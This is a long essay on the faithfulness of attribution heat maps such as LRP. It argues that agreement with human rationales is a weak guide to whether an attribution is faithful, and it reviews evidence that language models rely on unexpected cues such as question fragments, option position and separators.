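If faithful and unfaithful heat maps were equally common, and readers found 90% of the faithful ones and 10% of the unfaithful ones convincing, a convincing heat map would be faithful nine times out of ten. The argument therefore does not rule out plausibility as good evidence of faithfulness. But these rates are hard to find, because someone would have to sort heat maps into faithful and unfaithful ones without relying on how they look. The rates also depend on whether a shortcut is present, which is often what the auditor is trying to find out.

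Many unfaithful heat maps probably convince people. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that plausibility tests compare explanations with prior knowledge, which is independent of the model. Readers will therefore accept a heat map that highlights "dull" whether or not the network used the word. Adding readers does not solve this. A hundred English speakers will mostly agree about "dull", so their judgments measure plausibility precisely but add little evidence of faithfulness.

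An unconvincing heat map is just as hard to interpret. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) concludes that people cannot tell by visual inspection whether the model is behaving strangely or the explanation is bad.

### People who know something about the model

The second step of the argument assumes that people either understand the model or need the explanation, but many people partly understand the model and still need the explanation. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a neural network is called a black box because its calculations are too complicated for people to understand, although anyone who has the network can inspect them. An engineer may know, for example, that a model reads only the first 512 tokens of a review, and can immediately reject a heat map that highlights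 the 550th. The engineer may also be checking the explanation for someone else, such as a rejected loan applicant, who needs it even if the engineer does not.

This is a good objection to the argument as Jacovi and Goldberg state it. The best reply is that partial knowledge of a model is rarely enough to judge whether an attribution is faithful. Knowing the cut-off does not help anyone decide whether "film" or "dull" mattered more to the output, since the model reads both.

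General expertise may not help much either. Zheng and colleagues tested graduate students who knew machine learning, using models that select a few words from a text and classify it from those. The researchers replaced single words in sentences without changing the meaning, which sometimes changed the words the model selected. After seeing ten of the model's real decisions, the students had to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give. The study was small and did not test attributions, but it shows that people with relevant training may learn little about a model from examples of its behaviour.

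A second group of people know more because they trained the model to rely on a chosen word. They can judge an attribution by checking whether it finds that word, so the first two steps of the argument do not apply to them. But their judgement rests on knowing the word, and a program could make the same comparison. Results from such a model also have to carry over to ordinary models, where nobody knows in advance which words the model relies on.

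### People who can run the model

The first step of the argument is also too strong. A person can delete "film" and "dull" in turn and see which deletion changes the model's output more, without understanding how the network works. If the attribution is meant to show the effect of deleting each word, this test is enough to check how it ranks the two words.

Recent work on faithfulness supports this view. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in a common mathematical form with three parts: a set of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a way to combine the assessments. In all eight, the accuracy of an explanation depends on the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, not on people's opinions of the explanation. However, people do have to choose the three parts.

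Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this choice with an invented loan application. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. An attribution that divides the joint effect equally gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. People should decide whether "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the score or the most useful corrections, because that is a legal and ethical judgement. Once they have decided, the model's scores determine which factors qualify.

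All this is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline, which excludes human judgement of an explanation's quality. A person who deletes a word and reads off the logit makes no such judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg also list forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output, among the tests that bear on faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has a language model make the predictions instead, and measures faithfulness by their accuracy. Lyu et al. consider prediction a sensible test, but warn that people struggle to set aside their own view of the correct label when predicting, so plausibility can still affect the result.

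Other papers from 2026 state the requirement more generally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation and that it rely on something the explanation cannot influence. A reader's impression fails this requirement because the heat map helps to form that impression. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims about how a model works to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim that "film" matters more than "dull" becomes falsifiable once someone has said what would count against it.

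Researchers who exclude human judgement have no settled alternative. Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. A failed deletion test may mean that the attribution is wrong or that deletion was the wrong test, but even an attribution that people find convincing can fail it.

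### Agreement with people as evidence

LRP does not use a dictionary or any human annotations. If its highest scores still fall on the words that people would choose, one possible explanation is that the network uses those words and LRP has identified them. Ju and colleagues concede that one cannot completely deny the value of comparing attributions with human annotations when the method did not use any, because the similarity can be seen as coming from the model's own reasoning.

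They still argue that human annotations cannot be the standard for comparing methods quantitatively, because a model can rely on correlations that people would find absurd. Suppose method A matches the annotations on 60% of texts and method B on 50%. If the model relies on the annotated words in only half of the texts, B may be more faithful.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), which tests a variant of LRP on images, takes a similar position. It measures how far the pixels marked as relevant lie from a mask outlining the object in the picture. In one picture, the mask covers ice cream, but the network based its decision on other objects, so distance from the mask does little to show whether the pixels were relevant. The paper therefore treats agreement with the masks as an additional indicator alongside quantitative measures.

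Agreement may also have causes other than faithfulness. A method that gave high scores to rare words would usually rank "dull" above "the", for any network. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier research found that many other attribution methods give reasonable-looking explanations even for random networks, which have learned nothing. Researchers can rule out this cause by randomising the weights and checking whether the heat map changes.

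Human preferences can also enter through the choice of method, even if nobody trains LRP on annotations. If researchers try several rules and keep the one with the most sensible heat maps, that rule will agree with people partly because they selected it for that. This is Herman's worry about copying successful methods, and it applies to LRP because the look of heat maps has influenced which of its rules researchers use. The agreement would be better evidence of faithfulness if researchers had fixed the rules before seeing any heat maps.

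Training a model towards human annotations weakens the evidence further. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the label in up to 95% of the training images. During training, they also penalised some classifiers for attributions that fell outside the clothing. This penalty raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Showing the classifiers images of only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

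The attributions had therefore become closer to what people wanted to see without a matching change in the model's behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that neither greater plausibility nor greater robustness reliably came with greater faithfulness in perturbation tests. They studied image models, and their penalty acted directly on the attributions, which does not happen when someone applies LRP to an ordinary language model. The result therefore does not overturn the concession by Ju and colleagues, but it shows why they limit it to methods that use no human annotations.

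### The version that survives

The objections show that people can judge whether some attributions are faithful. But a person who has only the text, the output and the heat map cannot validate the attribution by inspecting it. People can add knowledge of the model, a planted answer or an experiment, but the validation then depends on that added information. Agreement with human reasons can add a little support in favourable conditions, though not enough to validate an attribution alone. Where a model uses a shortcut, agreement can favour an unfaithful attribution over a faithful one.

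Plausibility may still have value under this version of the argument. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility because it helps people make sense of things. If so, a heat map that readers find absurd may fail them even if it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal in their companion paper. They argue that users want to understand the decision and gain nothing from being persuaded that it was right, and that when the model is wrong, a system designed to be plausible turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. Their argument is convincing for heat maps used as evidence about a model, where an absurd heat map may be the most useful kind because it may reveal that the model itself is absurd.

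The companion paper also criticises the idea of faithfulness itself as "vague and incomplete", because users can take the same highlights to mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg want the model's actual process to match what users take the highlights to mean. Only human studies can show how people understand a heat map, and the original argument does not rule out using them for this. Researchers would then know which claim to test on the model.

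Recent papers still use the original distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the view that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. Sarpong and Commey contrast what the model does with what a person would do given the same input.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since they think a perfectly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They call for a formal definition of when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice, but they leave that definition and its tests to future work.

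Treating faithfulness this way makes inspection harder, because a reader would have to judge how far off the scores are as well as whether the right words stand out. Heat maps can hide the size of the error. If the software always gives the top word the strongest colour, scores of 0.4 for "film" and 0.2 for "dull" look the same as scores of 0.04 and 0.02. But deleting "film" lowers the logit by 0.5, so a score of 0.4 for that word is off by 0.1, while a score of 0.04 is off by 0.46.

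## Evidence that models decide on grounds people do not expect

A heat map that looks odd to people is evidence against the attribution method only if the model reasons roughly as people do. Experiments on real models give some idea of how often models decide on grounds people do not expect.

### Questions cut down to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested how little of an input a model needs to make the same prediction. Their procedure, input reduction, scores each word by how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when that word is left out. It deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the rest, and repeats while the prediction stays the same. To save computation, they estimated the scores from gradients, which led to the same deletions as leaving out each word in turn. They also tried several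 orders of deletion to find the shortest text that gave the same prediction.

Each of their three tasks has a two-part input, and they shortened only one part. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and in VQA, a model answers a question about a picture. They shortened the question in both. In SNLI, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral), and they shortened the hypothesis.

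On average, only 2.27 words remained on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Overall, the model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA, but single cases varied. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. One SNLI hypothesis shrank to "dancing" and kept the label "contradiction", but confidence dropped from 0.977 to 0.706.

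Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. The model's answers were correct on both versions, because reduction stops before the prediction changes. The last column of the table comes from a later step, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models to be less confident on reduced inputs.

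| Human accuracy (%) | Original | Reduced | Reduced, after fine-tuning the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Accuracy on neutral examples barely fell, perhaps because a fragment looks neutral. Workers also compared each reduced text with a text of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the reduced text 53.7% of the time on SQuAD, between 42% and 51% on SNLI, and 61.6% on VQA. On SQuAD and SNLI, the words that sufficed for the model looked little better to people than a random selection.

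In one SQuAD example, the paragraph says where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, the Panthers at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9. Its confidence fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only when the question had shrunk to "did practice Super?".

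An attribution that correctly predicted the effects of deletion would therefore give "Broncos" a low score. Most readers would think the method had made a mistake, since no other word in the question distinguishes the two teams. Feng and colleagues attribute the fault to the model, and note that leave-one-out scores would have revealed it.

### Reading comprehension without the question

Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a large reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and several answer options. The model reached 65.7% accuracy on the development set. When they replaced every question with an empty string, it chose the same option as before in 64.0% of cases. The share was 68.4% where its original answer had been correct and 55.4% where it had been wrong. The model therefore answered about 45% of all the questions correctly both with and without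 seeing them (65.7% × 68.4%). Where the prediction stayed the same, the probability of the chosen option usually fell by less than 0.1.

One RACE passage about noise mentions people who "optimistically thought" that industry awards would lead to quieter appliances. The question asks for the author's attitude to the awards, and the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". Suppose this is one of the cases where blanking the question changed almost nothing. A faithful attribution would then give the question's tokens a small total score and put most of the weight on the passage and the options. Readers would probably reject it, because people need to know what a question asks before they can answer it. A heat map with strong colour on "author's attitude" would look far more plausible to them but misdescribe the model, and they would be unlikely to notice the error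 if the map matched their own reasoning.

In the other 36% of cases, blanking the question changed the answer, so high scores on its tokens might well be right.

### What a stripped input shows about the full one

These models had not been trained on questions like "did" or on blank ones. This matters because, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a model that keeps its prediction when given only part of an input may never have needed the rest, or it may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data. The RACE model has to choose an option even without a question, so it might rely on clues in the options that have little influence on its choice when the question is present.

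The fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues gives this objection some support. It barely changed accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but the average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". A model's treatment of fragments can thus change a great deal while its accuracy on whole questions stays about the same. Some of the original effect was therefore overconfidence on strange inputs, which is also Feng and colleagues' explanation. Fine-tuning did much less on SNLI, where the average length rose only from 1.50 to 2.20 words.

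It is also a mistake to infer what a model does from what its training data would let it do. A model trained on SNLI hypotheses alone, without the premises, reaches 70% accuracy, so a model trained on both could get many answers right while ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether one did by rewriting premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label both times. For five of the six possible label changes, the model they tested got between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI examples right. For changes from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% right.

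Elazar and colleagues automated this kind of test by replacing the premise with one from a random other example. Each sentence is still natural, although the pair is unusual, and the correct label is nearly always neutral. They measured how often models changed their answer after initially predicting entailment or contradiction. Fine-tuned models did so in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, a small entailment dataset, but in only 47% to 82% on MNLI, a larger one. On MNLI, then, the models kept 18% to 53% of these predictions even after the premise that was supposed to justify them had been replaced. GPT-3 changed its answer on MNLI in 93% of cases without solved examples in its prompt, but in only 62% to 66% with them, even though the examples improved its accuracy.

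On SQuAD 2.0, models changed their answers about 98% of the time or more when they received the wrong paragraph. But SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, so models trained on it learn what to do when the paragraph does not help. The RACE model had no option to call a question unanswerable, so the SQuAD 2.0 result does not undermine the finding by Ju and colleagues. That finding shows that the question was often unnecessary for the prediction, but it does not show that the model ignored the question when it was there.

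### Option order and separators in large language models

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question avoids the objection, because the shuffled question is as ordinary as the original. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions.

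| | Direct answer | Direct answer, five solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model depended heavily on answer position, especially when the prompt contained solved examples. The gaps for the larger models are mostly small, but they may understate how many answers depend on position, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. The gaps also grow outside English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, against 3.6 in English, while DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. When a model picks B partly because of its position, a faithful attribution has to give some weight to the label or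 the tokens next to it, which no annotator would mark as a reason.

Punctuation can matter even more. Prompts often contain a few solved examples before the real question, with some character separating them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirty such characters and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice, but larger models were still sensitive to the character used. On a commonsense test, accuracy varied by 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 29.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

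Su and colleagues found that when a model had to look up entries in a list, good separators directed attention towards the tokens needed for the answer. A separator can therefore influence an answer without carrying any content. A heat map with strong colour on a stray "#" could be accurate for these models, even though it looks like noise.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four options of random words, and chose one option at random as correct. The content therefore gave no clue to the answer, and guessing gives 25%. They gave thirteen open models five solved examples, and in repeated runs they moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the test questions. Some models had a median accuracy above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. One model, GPT-OSS, cited the answers to the examples in its reasoning.

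A person given gibberish might also choose C after seeing five examples answered C, and random words are as far from ordinary text as the question "did". This experiment alone therefore shows only that the models can use such patterns. The results on real benchmarks are more informative. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with dashes and had the models write out the chosen answer, the variance in accuracy across answer positions fell to about a third of its original value, with little loss of average accuracy. The labels and the examples evidently influenced answers to sensible questions too.

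### Sentence patterns and filler words

Language models can also pick up on grammar that has nothing to do with the task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Each kind of fact always came in one grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern. When the researchers swapped in words of opposite meaning but kept the pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. When they instead put the facts into the pattern of another kind of fact, its accuracy fell to 40%.

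The best-known example from this work is the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model answered "France". In the controlled experiment, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time when random words filled the right pattern, which suggests that such cases are not typical. The model relied on the pattern together with some recognisable wording.

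Shaib and colleagues report similar drops in models they had not trained. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on reworded prompts in familiar patterns and 0.36 in unfamiliar ones. This evidence is weaker because they counted a pattern as unfamiliar if the model had already failed with its original wording, so some of the drop comes from how they sorted the prompts. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data in question.

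In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's internal representation, which measures how much of that text the token preserves. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" allowed the best reconstructions, and nouns and adjectives were among the worst, even though articles and commas are the tokens readers most readily dismiss as noise.

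They also measured accuracy after deleting such tokens. Deleting function words can change a sentence's meaning, so the most useful test is the one where GPT-4o removed only the words and punctuation it considered safe to delete. All four models tested still lost accuracy on both benchmarks. Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 40.3% on MMLU, and Mistral-7B fell from 37.3% to 31.2% on a test of reasoning over long texts. The losses are modest, and text without its commas is again somewhat unlike the training data. But the losses still make it harder to dismiss heat maps like the one in which CP-LRP gave much of the relevance to the start-of-text marker. If models gather information about a passage in tokens with little meaning of their own, a faithful attribution may have to highlight those tokens.

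### Where newer models come closer to people

Recent models seem to need the content of a question more than the models of 2018 did. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions with words removed. The mildest version dropped articles, prepositions and similar words, the next kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the harshest kept at most fifteen nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as more words were removed, in the worst cases to single digits. This is much closer to how people did on the reduced questions of Feng and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because *CAVEWOMAN* deleted words by part of speech, whereas input reduction searches for words that can be removed without changing a given model's answer. The same search might still find odd fragments for which GPT-5.4 gives the same answer as it does for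 the full question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) is a more direct successor to the RACE experiment. It tested twelve large language models on the answer options without the question. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Unlike the BERT model, these models can write out their reasoning, and in many cases they tried to work out the missing question, much as students who half know a subject do in exams. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, but only 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

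Other answers relied on shallow cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct option to "gas stove", it chose a wrong answer. Written reasoning may be unfaithful, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, although it passed three standard checks. If they are right about the guessing, an attribution that gives the question little weight might describe a model whose reasoning people would recognise.

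Models could still answer many questions on less recognisable grounds. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to answer from the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, and 93% on GoldenSwag, where prompting a model with only the options works less well. On MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, they reached 51% without the question or the picture it referred to. As with SNLI, these figures show that a model could use the options this way, but a model given the full input may not do so.

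Models that reason at length before answering come closest to behaving as people would expect. Li and colleagues found that the order of the options barely affected such models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), neither shuffling the options nor rewording the prompt meaningfully changed reasoning models' scores on the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% under three very different prompts.

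However, scores this high leave little room for a bias to appear. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only in models with roughly 60% to 95% accuracy. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly can lose at most a few points when the options change order, whether it follows the argument in the passage or uses another reliable cue. A faithful attribution would differ between these two cases even though the model's accuracy would look the same.

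## Comparing attributions with the words people mark as important

Once annotators have marked their rationales for a set of texts, a program can compare them with the attributions of any method or model, so evaluating another one requires no new annotation. But a model may not need the words people mark, such as "Broncos" in the question about the Super Bowl.

### Turning overlap into a number

An attribution gives every token a score, while annotators usually mark a token or leave it unmarked. Researchers therefore either keep only the highest-scoring tokens or use all the scores and judge the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues define measures for both in *ERASER*.

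Suppose people mark tokens A, B and C, and the attribution's top three are B, C and D. Two of the three chosen tokens are correct, so precision is 2/3. The attribution also finds two of the three marked tokens, so recall is 2/3. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Intersection over union divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. *ERASER* applies this measure to spans of text and counts a span as a match only if the result is above 0.5, so this attribution, at exactly 0.5, would not count.

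The area under the precision-recall curve can be computed without choosing a cutoff in the ranking. A common way is to go down the ranking, record the precision at each marked token, and average these values. For the ranking B, C, D, A, precision is 1 at B, 1 at C and 3/4 at A, so the average is 0.92.

If the model used only D, these scores are misleading:

| Top tokens | Token F1 | Intersection over union | Accurate about a model that used only D? |
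|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | No |
| B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.5 | Partly |
| D | 0 | 0 | Yes |

F1 also gives credit for luck. If people mark 6 words in a 20-word sentence, 6 words chosen at random will include 1.8 of them on average, for an F1 of 0.30. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the attribution and the annotators each mark 6 of 20 words, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If they share 4 marked words, they agree on 16 of the 20 words and kappa is 0.52. If they share only 2, kappa drops to 0.05, although F1 is still 0.33.

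### Annotators who disagree

Rationales depend on the instructions annotators receive. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with rationales, annotators had to mark words in both sentences of a contradiction but could mark only the hypothesis of a neutral pair. An attribution that highlights the premise of a neutral pair therefore scores lower, even if the model relied on the premise.

Annotators given the same instructions also disagree. DeYoung and colleagues report an F1 between human rationales of 0.62 on BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages) and 0.87 on FEVER (claims to check against evidence). *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that token-level explanations vary between raters, whether human or artificial.

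Researchers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which can produce a rationale that nobody gave. Suppose one annotator marks tokens A and B, another marks B and C, and a third marks A and C. Each token gets two votes, so the majority rationale is A, B and C. Each annotator scores an F1 of only 0.8 against it, while an attribution that selects all three tokens scores 1. A method can therefore outscore every annotator without being better at identifying the important words.

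Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, measured this kind of variation in both people and models. They asked 42 French speakers to classify excerpts from Belgian press articles as news or opinion and to highlight the words that led to each decision, using three colours to show how important the words were. They also trained CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, 100 times on the same 8,000 articles with different random seeds, and explained its predictions with LRP. Of the 60 excerpts, the first 26 readers had all classified 16 the same way, and the researchers chose ten of these to compare people with models.

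The study measured consistency by correlating each explanation with the average of the others in its group. People were more consistent than the models when only the most important word counted, but less consistent when every word counted. The two groups also differed in which words they marked as important. In one opinion piece, readers chose loaded verbs such as "gausser" (mock), while LRP gave more weight to connectives such as "toutefois" (however) and "car" (because), and to words at the beginnings and ends of sentences.

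All 100 models gave the same label on eight of the ten excerpts, yet their LRP scores differed. LRP always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so the differences must come from what each model learned in training. If all these attributions are faithful, one human rationale cannot match them all, and the models that agree with it most would be those that happen to rely on the words the readers marked.

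Bogaert and colleagues also sorted the LRP scores into four levels, assigning as many words to each level as readers had marked in the corresponding colour. This brought the models' consistency closer to the readers', and Bogaert and colleagues recommend such rounding to make heat maps more plausible. They caution that tied scores alone can raise correlations. Rounding also can't make the scores reflect the network more accurately, because it adds no information about the network.

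### LRP against models' own explanations

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares LRP with self-explanations, in which a language model lists the words that support its answer. The models were Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Mixtral (eight 7-billion-parameter experts), with no further training on the tasks.

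The first task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One set had 263 English sentences, each marked by about eight people. Another had 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian, marked by two native speakers per language. The second task was to find signs of forced labour in 989 English news articles. Brandl and Eberle tested four of the signs that the International Labour Organization defines, such as excessive overtime.

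Brandl and Eberle first had the model classify the text, then asked for its reasons only if the answer was correct. This avoids comparing an attribution for a wrong label with human reasons for the right one, but it limits the results to correct answers. In early trials on the reviews, models returned 80% of the words, whereas people had marked about 30%, so they told the models to return no more words than people had marked. For LRP, they started from the logit of the correct answer and kept as many top-scoring tokens as people had marked.

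The table gives agreement with people as Cohen's kappa.

| | Self-explanations | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, English | 0.53 to 0.60 (Mixtral 0.32 to 0.35) | Near 0, slightly higher for the Llama models on one set |
| Reviews, Danish and Italian | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 (Llama 3.1 0.54 to 0.59) | Around 0 |
| Abuse of vulnerability | 0.06 to 0.16 | Around 0 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 0.15 to 0.27 | Around 0 |
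| Excessive overtime | 0.15 to 0.37 | Around 0 |
| Physical and sexual violence | 0.24 to 0.44 | Around 0 |

Brandl and Eberle then tested faithfulness by masking the selected words and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Self-explanations did better for some models and tasks and LRP for others. Masking the words people had marked had about as much effect as masking the words selected by either method.

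On English reviews, agreement with people ranged from almost nothing to about 0.6, without a matching difference in measured faithfulness. Judging the methods by agreement alone would have meant dismissing LRP. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations because they are about as faithful as LRP and closer to what people would mark. That is a sensible reason to show them to lay users, but it also means agreement was a poor guide to faithfulness here.

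Brandl and Eberle do not know why self-explanations agree more with people. They suggest that training on human feedback may reward human-like explanations, and they cannot rule out that the models had seen the rationales during training. In either case, a model could list the words a person would mark without insight into its own computation.

The comparison is not entirely fair to LRP, because its highest scores usually went to tokens in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a class, while annotators marked only the review or article. The model may have depended on the instructions, since they told it what to do. Brandl and Eberle link these high scores to the limited effect of masking the tokens LRP selected. If the masking left the instructions intact, it did not test the tokens that LRP ranked highest. Equal results therefore do not show that the two methods describe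 the models equally well. A different LRP rule for attention might also have selected other words.

### Agreement that rises while faithfulness falls

A second comparison favoured attributions over self-explanations. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested attributions based on attention weights and gradients, but not LRP. Their tasks were e-SNLI, FEVER and naming the medical profession of the person in a short biography. They fine-tuned three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on each task.

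After fine-tuning, the best gradient attribution agreed with people more than self-explanations did for all three models on e-SNLI and FEVER. Masking its top words also changed the predicted label more often, so by this measure it was more faithful. On the biographies, the self-explanations of both Llama models agreed with people more than the best gradient attribution did, but were slightly less faithful, a difference of only a few texts.

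The results for Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning show that the two measures are only loosely connected. The table gives results for an attribution based on the size of the gradient.

| | F1 with people, before | F1 with people, after | Labels changed by masking, before | Labels changed by masking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 46.5 | 49.7 | 0% | 50.0% |
| FEVER | 38.0 | 40.4 | 15.0% | 12.3% |
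| Biographies | 40.8 | 46.9 | 30.3% | 15.9% |

Agreement rose by two to six points on every task, while the share of changed labels rose from zero to half on e-SNLI and fell on the other two. On e-SNLI before fine-tuning, even masking every word of the input never changed the label. The attribution still scored 46.5 against the human rationales, well above the 26.5 for random words. It therefore partly matched people's choice of important words, although the text made no difference to the model's answer. However, Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement using attributions for the correct label, whose probability could have changed without changing the answer.

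The share of changed labels also depends on things other than faithfulness. Models that had not been fine-tuned for e-SNLI tended to give the same answer to almost everything, so no attribution could score well. For the biographies, Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning led the models to use more clues, so masking a few no longer changed the answer.

Agreement may still provide some information about a model. During fine-tuning on FEVER, agreement between people and one gradient attribution rose with accuracy, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 depending on the model. The models were fine-tuned to classify, not to match human rationales, so they may have come to rely more on the evidence people use. In most cases after fine-tuning, masking the words people had marked changed the label at least as often as masking the top words of any attribution. This fits the favourable case Ju and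 colleagues allow for, in which the model uses the same words as people.

### Whether the two properties conflict

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found that a high score for faithfulness did not imply a high score for plausibility, measured as agreement with people, or the reverse. It also did not find the trade-off between the two that researchers often assume. The study applied nine variants of attribution methods to three kinds of network. Agreement with people was highest for Transformers, but seven of the nine variants were most faithful on a simpler convolutional network. The study still measures agreement, on the assumption that explanations closer to human reasoning are easier for users to understand.

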